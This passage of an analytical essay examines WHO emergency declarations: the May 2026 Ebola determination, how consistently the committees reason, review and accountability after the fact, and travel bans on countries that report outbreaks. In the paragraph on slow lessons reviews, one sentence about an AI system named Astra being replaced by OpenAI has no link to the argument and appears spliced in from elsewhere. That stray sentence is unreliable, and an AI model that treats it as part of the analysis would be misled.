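In the declaration of 17 May, WHO cited eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri province, and two confirmed cases in Kampala, the Ugandan capital. The two patients in Kampala had both travelled from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but had no apparent link to each other. The WHO also gave these reasons for concern:

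- Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak than officials had found.
- At least four health workers had died of what looked like a haemorrhagic fever, so the disease was probably spreading in clinics.
- Fighting and constant movement of people in Ituri would make patients and their contacts hard to trace.
- No vaccine or treatment for this virus had approval.

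Few cases had been confirmed, and the WHO admitted "significant uncertainties" about how many people had the disease and how far it had spread. Tedros treated this uncertainty as a reason to act, whereas in January 2020 the COVID-19 committee had treated a lack of information as a reason to wait. Tedros's approach in 2026 seems better for a dangerous disease, because an outbreak usually looks smaller than it is when testing has barely begun.

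Haste caused one mistake. The first version of the statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa. A further test was negative, and the WHO corrected the statement the same day. The error did no harm because the determination did not depend on that case, but a declaration based on one or two results would be more vulnerable to such an error.

The record supports Tedros's statement, also reported in Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat*, that this was the first determination of its kind. In the eight earlier cases in the table, a committee met first. Even before the 2024 amendments, the regulations allowed a Director-General to declare with the affected state's agreement, but nobody had used that route. Using it this time depended on both governments' consent, and WHO thanked them for their "frankness" about the risk to their neighbours.

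The committee met on 19 May and agreed with Tedros that the epidemic was a PHEIC and not a pandemic emergency. This was like a confirming review, except that the members could only advise. A committee is probably less likely to object to a decision that has already been announced, so its agreement is weaker evidence that the declaration was sound than it looks. The size of the outbreak is better evidence. Officials had 51 confirmed cases and almost 600 suspected cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 20 May, according to WHO.

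### Do the committees reason consistently?

Two groups of researchers have examined the committees' reasoning using what the committees published. Mullen and colleagues reviewed 66 statements on nine events, from the 2009 influenza pandemic to the first weeks of COVID-19. They recorded which of the three criteria each statement mentioned, how the committee explained them, and other factors it mentioned, such as gaps in knowledge and large gatherings. They found that the committees often did not explain which criteria an event had met and applied the criteria inconsistently.

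The Zika committee recommended a declaration without mentioning a risk of international spread or a need for a coordinated response, although 25 countries in the Americas had reported cases. The 2016 yellow fever committee found both a risk of international spread and a need for more international support, but advised against a declaration. For H1N1 and Zika, the committees cited how little was known about the virus as a reason to call the event extraordinary. MERS and COVID-19 also came from new viruses, but the committees never called either event extraordinary in the statements that Mullen and colleagues read. The polio committee treated the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, as a reason for concern about spread, but the MERS committee did not, even though MERS was circulating mainly in Saudi Arabia.

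Hemmat and colleagues extended the work to 101 statements, covering ten committees between April 2009 and November 2023, seven of which ended in a declaration. They drew their themes from the texts instead of checking the statements against a fixed list. They found the same inconsistency, but also some improvement after COVID-19 began. The average statement grew from 1,020 words to 2,992 and included more evidence about how the disease was spreading. The mpox committee of 2022 was the first to discuss all three criteria clearly when deciding whether to recommend a declaration. However, when it advised ending that emergency, it mainly discussed falling case numbers and long-term management and did not go through the criteria in the same way.

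These findings have limits. Only one team member did the initial coding in the 2025 study, and longer statements are not necessarily better reasoned. The two groups also disagree about the first H1N1 statement. Mullen and colleagues record that the committee found all three criteria satisfied, while Hemmat and colleagues find no explicit mention that the event was extraordinary, perhaps because Mullen's group also counted reasons that a statement only implied. More importantly, both groups studied published statements, and a committee may publish a poor account of a careful discussion. Mullen and colleagues acknowledge this. They also left out the press conferences after the meetings, where Directors-General and committee chairs sometimes explained more.

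Even so, published reasons matter because they are all that most governments see. Without them, a health minister in a country with no expert on the committee cannot tell whether an outbreak failed to qualify because it was less dangerous or because the members used a different test. Mullen and colleagues recommended that committees list the evidence for each criterion and include experts in global health law, because none had served on one. The WHO's statement of 17 May 2026 gave the evidence for each criterion, but it came from the Director-General, not a committee.

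The committees' inconsistent reasoning has not always led to wrong decisions. They never recommended a declaration for MERS, despite ten meetings between 2013 and 2015 and an outbreak of 186 cases and 38 deaths in South Korea, and no global epidemic followed. The yellow fever outbreak of 2016 and a smaller Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 also ended without a declaration. Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the 2009 influenza pandemic, but most of its mistakes have been declaring too late. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only twelve events. It also partly reflects which mistakes are visible, since deaths from an outbreak that grows while a committee waits are easier to see than the harm from a needless declaration, which is mostly lost trade and travel.

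### Whether the alarm brought help

WHO's 2026 declaration was quick and correct, but the epidemic still grew very large. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths by 22 August, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), a summary by a European society of infectious disease specialists. The Emergency Committee met for the second time on 18 August and found the epidemic's continuing rapid growth to be "of grave concern" (WHO). At that meeting and the next, on 17 November, it advised Tedros to keep the emergency in force, and he did. By mid-November there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, with 400 to 500 new cases a week, according to a joint statement from the United Nations and its partners in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). Kenya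 had reported nine cases linked to a traveller, and Nigeria one.

Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* (2026) reported that cases and deaths were rising at about twice the rate of the first six months of the West African epidemic, when the WHO had taken 138 days to declare an emergency. The faster declaration may still have helped. The virus had already been spreading for several weeks, no vaccine had been approved, and much of the epidemic was in a war zone. Better testing may also have found cases that would have been missed in West Africa in 2014.

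A good deal of help did arrive. Tedros released another $3.4 million from the WHO's emergency fund within three days of the declaration. Laboratories able to test for the virus increased from two to more than two dozen. Nearly 100 organisations were working in the affected areas by November, and there were close to 2,000 treatment beds. Health workers stopped rapid transmission in most of the places where the outbreak had begun.

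Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, said that donors had paid only $1.3 billion of the $2.9 billion they had pledged, according to *Ebola in Congo, l'Oms conferma l'emergenza internazionale*, an article on the small Italian health site Tuo Benessere. Some health workers had reportedly gone unpaid since August, and there had been strikes. The WHO had also verified at least 94 attacks on health services in the six months since the declaration. Two-thirds of confirmed deaths happened outside treatment centres, a sign that health workers were still finding patients too late.

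Uganda fared very differently after the same declaration. It confirmed 20 cases and two deaths and found no new cases after 16 July, and its outbreak officially ended on 27 August. The government had acted quickly, screening travellers at the border and postponing the annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw up to two million people. Uganda's task was easier, because its first cases were travellers from abroad and it did not have to fight the disease during an armed conflict. But the contrast suggests that a declaration helps most where a government can act on it at once.

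Governments outside the affected countries often don't follow WHO's recommendations. Opinio Juris noted in 2020 that states had not complied with those from earlier emergencies. In its recommendations of 22 May 2026, WHO advised against suspending flights from the affected countries or refusing entry to people arriving from them. In November Tedros said that some countries were still applying blanket travel restrictions, which he thought slowed the response and discouraged governments from reporting outbreaks quickly (RTTNews' *Ebola Cases More Than Double In 3 Months In DR Congo* (2026)).

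One argument for early declarations, made in the Lancet comment of 2020, is that a delay may lead governments and donors to think an event needs no extra effort. That is plausible, and the underfunded Ebola response of 2018–19 gives it some support. But in 2026 donors had the warning twelve days after the first alert, and six months later they had paid less than half of what they had promised.

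## What has review after the fact changed?

Several bodies review how the WHO Director-General uses the power to declare an emergency. The Emergency Committee meets again during the emergency and can advise ending it. Other panels report later on how the WHO acted. None of these bodies can cancel a declaration, so their influence depends on whether Directors-General follow their advice and whether member states change the rules.

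### Nobody can annul a determination

No court can annul a WHO emergency determination, as *The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers* (Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal, 2022) explains. States can sue one another at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, but they cannot sue an organisation such as the WHO there. The court can also give advisory opinions, which interpret the law without enforcing it. In national courts, legal immunity has blocked every attempt to sue an international organisation.

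The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has drafted articles on the responsibility of international organisations, under which a state could demand redress from the WHO. But the state would have to show a breach of international law, and an unwise determination is probably not one if the Director-General followed the procedure. Even a state with a good case would struggle to find a court to hear it.

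The regulations give the World Health Assembly no power to annul a determination. A state could use the Assembly's dispute procedure to argue that the Director-General had misapplied the definition of an emergency. If the Assembly agreed, the Director-General would find it very hard to continue the emergency, but the regulations don't require it to end. The Assembly's other options are indirect. Member states can expand or shrink the WHO's powers, and Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal suggest that a critical report could affect a later election for Director-General.

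The law is even weaker when a Director-General fails to act. Lawyers have done far less to work out whether an organisation is responsible for *not* using its emergency powers. States therefore have the least remedy when the WHO declares an emergency too late, which accounts for most of its mistakes.

### Checks while the emergency lasts

The closest thing to a confirming review is the next meeting of the Emergency Committee, which meets regularly because temporary recommendations expire after three months. Its members may be the same experts who advised on the declaration, in which case they are judging their own advice. The Director-General still makes the decision.

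None of the nine emergencies ended at its first three-month review. The shortest, for Zika, lasted a little over nine months. The 2009 influenza emergency ran for more than fifteen months, although the disease had turned out to be fairly mild for most people. Strong reviews would probably have ended at least one emergency early, though perhaps all nine were real and slow to fade, which is easy to believe of Ebola and COVID-19.

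A renewal can also widen the advice. The recommendations from the COVID-19 committee's seventh meeting, in April 2021, included regulating wet markets more strictly and discouraging trade in wild animals that might pass diseases to people. That may be good policy, but it was meant to prevent the next pandemic and did little about the current one. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal call the recommendation exceptional and note that the article on temporary recommendations does not explicitly provide for such long-term matters. States could not have challenged it, though they could ignore it without breaking any rule.

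### Inquiries afterwards

Lessons reviews of three emergencies show how long such inquiries take and what tends to follow.

| Inquiry | Who sat | Report | Time after the determination | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, on influenza | Members of European national parliaments | June 2010 | 14 months | A resolution calling for more transparency |
| IHR Review Committee on influenza | Experts whom the Director-General appointed | May 2011 | 24 months | The World Health Assembly endorsed it, and the WHO began to name Emergency Committee members at the outset |
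| Ebola Interim Assessment Panel | Outside experts whom the WHO commissioned | July 2015 | 11 months | The WHO promised faster and more open decisions |
| IHR Review Committee on Ebola | Experts whom the Director-General appointed | May 2016 | 21 months | The Assembly accepted the report and did nothing further |
| IHR Review Committee on COVID-19 | Experts whom the Director-General appointed | May 2021 | 15 months | The Assembly amended the regulations in 2024 |
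| Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, on COVID-19 | Outside experts, with two former national leaders as co-chairs | May 2021 | 15 months | The same amendments, and negotiations on a pandemic agreement |

An IHR Review Committee is separate from the Emergency Committee. The Director-General convenes it under Article 50 to advise on how the regulations are working. Its recommendations aren't binding, but the Director-General has to send its report to the Assembly, where every member state can read it and ask questions. This makes its review the most useful of the WHO's own reviews for a government that had no expert on the Emergency Committee.

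The Ebola panel wrote that "independent and courageous decision-making" by the Director-General and the secretariat, the WHO's permanent staff, had been absent in the early months of the crisis. It also proposed a new WHO emergency centre overseen by an independent board. According to Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal, the secretariat did not take up this proposal in its formal response, and said little about how it would achieve the improvements it promised. A separate panel of academics from Harvard and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine went further, recommending that the UN Secretary-General create a permanent accountability commission for outbreaks.

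The WHO did set up a standing overseer in 2016, the Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee. Its members, whom the Director-General appoints, monitor the WHO's emergencies programme and report to member states through the Executive Board. Like the other bodies, the committee cannot give orders. But it does not have to wait for someone to commission an inquiry, and it published its first assessment of the WHO's COVID-19 response in May 2020, less than four months after the declaration.

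That is quick for a lessons review. The inquiries in the table took between 11 months and two years to report, and changes to the rules took longer. The Assembly amended the regulations more than four years after the COVID-19 declaration, and the amendments took effect for most states more than a year after that. A lessons review that took this long would cover an AI system its developer had already replaced, as OpenAI soon replaced Astra, but it could still improve how the next system is handled.

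The COVID-19 reviews also paid little attention to holding the WHO accountable. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal point out that the Review Committee's section on accountability covered only whether states had obeyed the regulations, not how the WHO had used its own powers. The Independent Panel treated national governments as the main duty-bearers and wanted a stronger WHO in emergencies, but proposed no matching way to hold it to account. This is partly a matter of emphasis, since governments did make most of the decisions in 2020. Still, a government harmed by a bad determination would most want to know whether the WHO had used its powers properly, and the reviewers did not ask that.

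Scrutiny from outside the WHO can be more critical. In 2015 the UN Secretary-General appointed a high-level panel on health crises, which blamed the secretariat for much of the delay over Ebola. National parliaments can also hold inquiries, but the influential ones tend to be in countries that fund the WHO. Voluntary contributions from governments and private donors fund most of its operations, and a donor can withdraw them. During the COVID-19 pandemic the United States threatened to leave the organization. A small state has a vote in the Assembly but cannot make a comparable threat. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal also warn that if every government that disliked a decision opened its own inquiry, the WHO might be unable to do anything.

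### SARS, 2003: a power first taken, then granted

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new form of pneumonia, emerged in China in November 2002. The regulations then in force dated from 1969 and covered only a few diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever. They also stopped the WHO from publicising an outbreak without the affected state's approval. The World Health Assembly had asked for a revision in 1995, but negotiations had made little progress, partly because negotiators could not agree on how to define a threat from diseases that did not yet exist.

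Chinese officials at first denied the SARS outbreak, but the WHO heard about it from other sources. In March 2003 the Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, declared it a worldwide health threat. From April the WHO advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and neighbouring Guangdong, and it later extended the warnings to ten areas in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Canada. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, stresses that the WHO had no mandate for these warnings and issued some of them against the explicit wishes of the governments concerned. The WHO also publicly rebuked China for withholding information, although the 1969 rules allowed China to do so.

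Some scholars have defended the warnings by citing the WHO's constitution, which makes it the "directing and co-ordinating authority on international health work". But the constitution also provides for emergency aid when governments request or accept it, and it is debatable whether the affected governments had accepted anything like the warnings. Those governments protested in public while working to meet the WHO's conditions for lifting them.

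SARS infected 8,096 people and killed 774, and the outbreak ended within months. Most governments regarded the WHO's handling as a success. The secretariat encouraged this view by publishing accounts in which it presented SARS as the model of a new kind of threat that required a stronger WHO. The 2005 regulations then gave the Director-General a permanent legal basis for much of what Brundtland had done without one.

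Kreuder-Sonnen calls such a sudden expansion an "authority leap", to distinguish it from the gradual way bureaucracies usually acquire new tasks. He thinks it became permanent here mainly because of precedent. After years of stalled talks, supporters of a stronger WHO could point to measures that had been tried and seemed to have worked. Other powerful states had little reason to object, because they gained protection from the disease while China and Canada bore the burden. He thinks leaps like this need at least the tacit consent of the most powerful states.

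The success may have been partly luck. SARS was not highly contagious, so it was easier to contain than influenza would have been, and nobody knows how much the travel warnings contributed. The Assembly also attached conditions to the power it granted. The 2005 regulations require the WHO to consult the affected states and a committee, and they set expiry dates, none of which applied in 2003. They also direct recommendations to governments, whereas in 2003 the WHO addressed travellers directly. Heath (2016), in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*, sees this last change as a modest attempt to restrain the WHO, but doubts that it makes much difference, since the WHO publishes its recommendations and travellers can read them.

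### Influenza, 2009: the backlash

Margaret Chan, then Director-General, made the first determination under the new regulations in April 2009, for the H1N1 influenza known as swine flu. Much of the later anger was about a separate WHO plan for influenza pandemics, which was not part of the IHR and had six phases of alert with ready-made advice for each. The WHO had a deadly bird flu in mind when it wrote the plan, and Heath argues that the plan's rules did not fit a relatively mild disease. The WHO still kept moving up the phases, and on 11 June it declared phase 6, a full pandemic. By then it had quietly deleted from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths.

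Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014), in *WHO decides on the exception?*, report that 22 European governments had signed advance contracts for vaccine that would take effect if a pandemic was declared. When the WHO declared phase 6, its pandemic phase, eleven of these contracts took effect, and governments had to buy large quantities of vaccine that they never used.

The WHO had also kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret, apart from the chair's, to protect them from outside influence. It published the names only after the emergency ended in August 2010, and many members turned out to have close ties to drug companies that had profited from the emergency. Critics suspected that industry had influenced the decisions, and this was hard to disprove because nobody outside had been able to check the members' interests at the time.

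The first formal inquiry came from outside the WHO. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a European human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened hearings in early 2010. WHO officials came to explain themselves, although the parliamentarians could not compel them to. The resulting resolution criticised serious shortcomings in how the WHO had reached its decisions, but did not accuse it of wrongdoing.

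The WHO's own Review Committee held public sessions, heard from outside critics and reported in 2011. It found no direct evidence that industry had influenced the decisions, but it criticised the WHO for handling conflicts of interest badly, keeping the names of Emergency Committee members secret and failing to dispel suspicion about its changing description of a pandemic. It accepted that the changes matched what the WHO had meant by the word. Chan had appointed both committees, so the finding on industry influence would have carried more weight from a body with no connection to her. The public hearings and the Review Committee's willingness to criticise her organisation on other points make the finding more credible.

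The reforms that followed were narrow. When Chan declared the West African Ebola emergency in August 2014, the WHO published the committee members' names with its recommendations. Two weeks later, in the Völkerrechtsblog post *The WHO's new emergency powers* (2014), Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen praised this openness and judged that the WHO was handling the crisis well. Later reviews, however, found that the WHO had waited far too long to declare the emergency.

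The backlash may have contributed to that wait. Heath cites press reports in which diplomats suggested that the WHO had hesitated over Ebola because critics had accused it of exaggerating swine flu. This evidence is thin, and there are other explanations, such as budget cuts to the WHO's emergency staff. Leaked emails show that senior officials were also so worried about offending the affected countries that they regarded a declaration as a last resort. But a review that focuses on overreaction and hidden interests does seem likely to make the next Director-General more cautious, and in 2014 the danger was too much caution.

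### Which emergency powers survive

Member states made the WHO's emergency powers permanent after SARS but demanded limits on them after swine flu. Kreuder-Sonnen explains the difference in *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, an E-International Relations article that summarises his book. In his account, the powers of international organisations usually grow in a crisis. Afterwards, those who gained from the growth try to keep the powers (a "ratchet"), and those who lost try to reverse it (a "rollback"). The side that persuades other governments and the public wins, because an international organisation has no police and needs its members to accept its authority.

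The argument is mostly about whether the measures were proportionate. Supporters of the power are more persuasive if people still see the threat as serious and can see that the measures worked. Critics are more persuasive if the measures were very intrusive, especially if they overrode individual rights, or if the danger has faded or turned out to be small. On this account, the WHO had a strong case after SARS, because the disease was deadly, it disappeared after the WHO acted, and only a few governments were harmed. Its case was weak after swine flu, because the disease was mild and governments had spent a great deal on vaccine.

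Applying this theory after the event risks assuming that whoever won had the more persuasive case. Kreuder-Sonnen avoids some of this by tying persuasion to conditions that others can check, such as how long people regard a crisis as severe. A harder problem is that his two WHO examples differ in what was at stake. The Assembly granted a legal power after SARS, but it took none away after swine flu. "Rollback" is a strong word for the second case, because the Director-General had the same authority to declare an emergency in 2014 as in 2009, and the WHO only had to use it more openly.

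His 2019 article gives reasons to expect such an imbalance. Powerful states have usually consented to the new powers and tend to benefit from them, and international organisations often need large majorities to undo a decision. So the critics start at a disadvantage, and may find it easier to win better procedures than to get a power removed.

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen describe a further danger, the "emergency trap". Once an organisation has a standing power to declare emergencies, each new declaration is easier, and officials have an incentive to treat more problems as emergencies because this extends their reach. A parliament, courts and a critical press might stop a national government from doing this, but such restraints are much weaker at the international level. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen cite the WHO's 2009 declaration of an influenza pandemic as an example.

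They suggest several remedies, including legal or political review after the event. The most radical is to stop letting the Director-General decide both whether an emergency exists and what to recommend about it. For example, a committee of member states could have to formally declare the emergency before the WHO's officials choose the measures. This would be a strong check on a Director-General who declares too readily, but it wouldn't help with one who waits too long, and the committee would probably add to the delay.

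COVID-19 is an awkward test of Kreuder-Sonnen's theory, because the WHO made no authority leap in 2020. Tedros used a power that the 2005 regulations had already given him, and much of the criticism was that he used it late, so states argued about whether to strengthen it. The severity and length of the pandemic helped those who wanted to. But it was much harder to show that the alarm had worked, since a global disaster followed it, and governments also feared for their reputations and trade.

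The outcome was similarly mixed. The 2024 amendments added a higher level of alarm but no power to bind states, and negotiators dropped the early action alert. This loosely fits Kreuder-Sonnen's theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the amendments needed wide agreement and governments accepted the changes that required least of them. The theory better explains why nobody cut back the WHO's power, which is that after COVID-19 it was hard to argue that the organization had overreacted.

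The emergency trap theory fits the evidence less well. Most of the WHO's declarations after 2009 came late, and it never declared an emergency for MERS, whereas a strong trap would have made it eager to declare them. The theory probably overestimates how much the WHO gains from declaring an emergency. As Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal note, a declaration gives the organisation no access to extra funding, and many states regard one as a punishment. A Director-General who needs the goodwill of governments has reasons to avoid declaring one.

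Practice has moved somewhat in the direction that Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen feared. Directors-General declared five emergencies in the twelve and a half years before 2020 and have declared four in the nearly seven years since. In 2022 Tedros declared one without his committee's support, and in 2026 he declared another before the committee had met. Both steps gave the Director-General more freedom. But the numbers are small, and his haste in 2026 looks justified. The 2021 recommendation on wildlife markets is a better example of an emergency power spreading into ordinary policy, but it was only one item of non-binding advice.

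### Experts who must take political decisions

Heath attributes the WHO's trouble to asking experts to make political decisions. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people are ill and how fast a disease is spreading. Whether an outbreak is bad enough to justify disrupting trade and travel is a political question, because it depends on whose losses matter and how much. The WHO's authority rests on its expertise, so it is uncomfortable making such choices openly. Heath argues that it has tried to avoid appearing to make them, either by deferring to someone else or by claiming to follow a rule, and that the results have been hard to defend as science or as politics.

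In March 2014 Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity with staff in the region, warned that the Ebola outbreak was unprecedented. The WHO's headquarters in Geneva let its African regional office lead the response, on the reasonable principle that governments are primarily responsible for outbreaks on their own territory. But people inside and outside the WHO had known for years that the regional offices were weak, that political appointees ran many of them, and that they had little accountability to Geneva.

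On 20 July a passenger carrying Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, Nigeria, and the WHO treated the flight as the moment when the outbreak became an international problem. Heath calls this justification "paper thin". The virus had already spread across three countries, and the regulations require only a risk of international spread. He thinks the WHO seized on the flight because it needed something that looked like a rule so that it could take over from the regional office without openly judging that the office or the governments had failed.

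The 2009 influenza plan had offered the same kind of cover. As long as the WHO seemed to be applying its six phases mechanically, nobody needed to ask who had chosen the policy. When swine flu proved mild, the WHO removed the references to severity and went on, rather than admit that the plan did not suit this virus and change course. This made it clear that officials had been exercising discretion all along. Publishing the committee members' names afterwards helped, but did not explain why a small group of doctors and scientists should advise on questions with such wide economic and social effects.

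Heath proposes three principles for a better process. One of them, *managed decentralization*, would let local and regional authorities lead until they can no longer cope. The decision to take over would depend on an open assessment of their capacity. In 2014, the WHO would have had to ask in March or April whether the African office and the three governments could manage. It had no procedure or vocabulary for raising that question.

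*Epistemic openness* addresses the committee's narrow expertise, as the WHO has drawn its members largely from the sciences, medicine and health policy. A more open process would also hear from people who know about trade, transport, law or the communities affected by the measures, and it would consider warnings from outside official channels, such as the one from Médecins Sans Frontières. Heath observed that, up to 2016, the Director-General and the committee always avoided open disagreement. *Forced dissent* addresses this habit by giving someone a duty to put the opposing case. The mpox committee of 2022 came close to this when the WHO published its members' arguments on both sides.

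The obvious objection is that all this takes time, and spreading authority more widely has already caused delays twice. In 2014 the WHO left matters to its regional office and declared the emergency more than four months after the first alert. In January 2020 the committee's split delayed the COVID-19 declaration by a week. A virus keeps spreading while officials meet, so for a fast-moving danger it may be better to let one official decide overnight and accept the occasional mistake.

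This reply is strong against Heath's principles if a decision has to wait for them, but it explains 2014 less well than it seems to. The WHO had decentralised the response without managing it, because nobody had decided what would end the arrangement. More openness would probably have sped up the response, since a staff member in the African office had seen that a stronger one was needed and tried to raise this with Geneva, where officials advised restraint. In 2020 the committee's split delayed Tedros only because he waited for its members to resolve it, which the regulations did not require.

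Dissent can also come after a declaration, as the order of events in May 2026 would have allowed. An official can then act quickly and still face an organised case against the decision. But the members who make that case can only advise the official who has already decided. Forced dissent would be a much stronger safeguard if the people hearing it could end the emergency themselves, but the WHO has no body with that power.

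## What do weaker states gain and lose from a declaration?

Malawi and China each have one vote in the World Health Assembly, which elects the Director-General from a shortlist that the WHO's smaller Executive Board draws up. Poorer countries can have real influence on that vote, since the WHO's African Region alone has 47 of about 190 members. All seven candidates for the next election, due in May 2027, attended a conference in Ethiopia in November 2026, according to *CPHIA 2026 Closes in Addis Ababa* (2026), a statement by the host, Africa CDC.

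Elections are a poor way to hold a Director-General to account for a single determination, because they come every five years and cover everything the Director-General has done. A Director-General can serve only two terms, so one in a second term no longer faces re-election. Tedros had already won his last term when he overruled the mpox committee in 2022 and when he declared the Ebola emergency in 2026 before a committee had met. Not facing re-election may have helped him act early, but it also meant that member states could not vote him out if he was wrong.

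Between elections, a state's standing depends on whether the disease is in its territory, because only affected states have the right to be consulted and to propose ending the emergency.

### Barriers against the countries that report

Governments that report an outbreak often lose trade and visitors. Against the WHO's advice, 47 states imposed trade or travel barriers over H1N1 influenza in 2009, and 44 did so over Ebola in 2014, each close to a quarter of the WHO's members. The United States, which had one of the highest H1N1 case counts, was the target of most of the pork bans. Both state totals come from *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017), which examined whether the WHO's own declaration had prompted the barriers.

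More than four months passed between the first report of the West African Ebola epidemic and the declaration, which made it easier for Worsnop to separate the effect of the declaration from that of the disease. Using newspapers and government documents, she recorded whether and when each of 194 states imposed a barrier between March 2014 and January 2015. She counted visa restrictions, cancelled flights and demands for a certificate that a traveller was free of Ebola, since the WHO had recommended none of these measures.

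Only Gambia and Bahrain imposed barriers before the declaration of 8 August. Other states began the next day, and almost half of the 44 acted within about two weeks. In a statistical model that held the number of Ebola cases constant, about 1.3 more states a day imposed barriers in those two weeks than at other times, or roughly 18 extra states in total. The numbers of cases and deaths did not predict new barriers. Press coverage did, but the increase in those two weeks remained after accounting for it. Rich states were no more likely than poor ones to act in those two weeks, which counts against the idea that frightened rich governments pressed the WHO to declare an emergency and then closed their own borders.

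This is good evidence that the declaration affected when states acted, but weaker evidence that it caused barriers that would never otherwise have existed. A second wave of bans began in October, around the time a nurse in Texas caught the disease. Without the declaration, some governments that acted in August might have joined that wave instead. Spain's first case, on 7 August, might also have caused some of the bans. Worsnop replies that the WHO's meetings were already under way, but this only shows that the Spanish case did not cause the declaration.

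Her explanation for the barriers is persuasive, though. All governments would be safer if nobody punished countries for reporting outbreaks. But once an outbreak begins, ministers want to be seen doing something, and a travel ban lets them say that they tried. The WHO can tell them that the ban is useless, but they face almost no consequences for ignoring this advice. A declaration singles out one outbreak as serious without increasing the consequences of overreacting.

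The WHO can name states that impose excessive barriers, but it didn't do so over H1N1 or Ebola. It counted 47 such states over Ebola, but an official told Worsnop that the organisation did not plan to publish the list. This is understandable, because the WHO needs money and cooperation from the same governments. The states harmed by the barriers have little recourse. The older regulations let a government complain to the Director-General about another's restrictions, but only Turkey ever did so formally, over limits that Bulgaria and Romania placed on its goods during a cholera outbreak in 1970. Under the 2005 regulations, the Director-General takes up a dispute between two states only if both agree.

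Many of the governments that barred travellers over Ebola in 2014 and 2015 were not powerful either. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) used government, travel and news websites and enquiries to embassies to gather usable information on 187 states. Fifty-eight had gone beyond the WHO's advice, and 43 of those had banned foreigners arriving from the worst-affected countries. The total of 58 is higher than Worsnop's count partly because she left out states that only required quarantine. Of the 43 bans, 18 were in the WHO's African Region, 15 were in the Americas, many of them on Caribbean islands, and only one was in Europe. Among lower-middle-income countries, 32% banned entry, compared with 18% of rich ones.

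A small island with one hospital has better reason to fear a single Ebola patient than France does. Still, some of the measures could not have worked. Afghanistan required visitors to show a certificate that they did not have Ebola, but the laboratory test can miss the virus until the third day of symptoms, and symptoms may take three weeks to appear.

Barriers also give governments a reason to hide the next outbreak. Worsnop's later study, *Concealing Disease*, examined how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found evidence that unwillingness to report contributed to delays. Governments also need the capacity to detect outbreaks. Field epidemiologists surveyed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* described shortages of staff, tests and money as major obstacles. But better laboratories would not help much if officials expected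 to be punished for reporting what they found.

### Omicron and Ebola: the bans continue

COVID-19 had been an international emergency for almost two years when scientists detected the Omicron variant in Botswana and South Africa in November 2021 and quickly shared its genetic sequence publicly. The WHO named it a variant of concern, and many rich countries immediately banned travel from southern Africa, causing severe losses for the region's tourism industry, according to *The End of the Beginning?*. The WHO made no new emergency determination, so this case is better evidence of what states lose by reporting than of what they lose from a declaration.

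The bans came too late to keep Omicron out. The United States restricted entry on 26 November, but the first American known to have the variant had flown home from South Africa on 22 November (*Critical national response in coping with Omicron variant*). Britain, the first country to stop flights, lifted its ban on 15 December, by which time Omicron was the dominant strain there (*Omicron*).

Travel bans sometimes help. In 2021 Canada banned flights from India for five months to keep out the Delta variant. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* used viral genomes to trace 206 separate arrivals of Delta during the ban, compared with about 1,100 expected without it. The benefit shrank as Delta spread elsewhere and travellers came through other countries. So the WHO's general advice against bans may be too sweeping for a virus that spreads easily through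 the air, at least early on. However, the country that reported the virus loses as much from a successful ban as from a failed one, and nobody compensates it.

Fear of an outbreak does economic damage even without an official ban. Hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during SARS, and tourism fell throughout Africa after the West African Ebola epidemic, including in countries with no cases (*Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*).

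The same pattern followed the Ebola determination of May 2026. Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry for travellers from the affected countries within two days, according to MyJoyOnline's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*. The United States, Canada and the Bahamas soon imposed bans that also covered South Sudan, although the outbreak was in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Uganda closed its border with the Democratic Republic of the Congo for four weeks, exempting cargo and aid workers, and Rwanda, another neighbour, refused entry to foreigners who had recently been there, according to Tasamba's (2026) *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*.

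Long before his complaint in November, Tedros asked governments at the end of May to reconsider the bans (Ada Derana's *WHO urges countries to reconsider travel restrictions amid Ebola outbreak* (2026)). In Kampala a week later, he argued that restrictions on Uganda were unnecessary because the country was reporting openly (allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026)).

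But in October, two travellers who had passed through Uganda tested positive in Kenya and Nigeria. The first had been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and officials suspected that the second had too. Uganda then barred anyone who had been in that country from changing planes on its territory (Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting to curb Ebola* (2026)). Uganda had itself suffered from barriers, but its citizens would easily accept the reason for this one. Governments with few hospital beds take a real risk when they keep their borders open, and the benefit, honest reporting everywhere, goes mostly to others.

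### Money and vaccines

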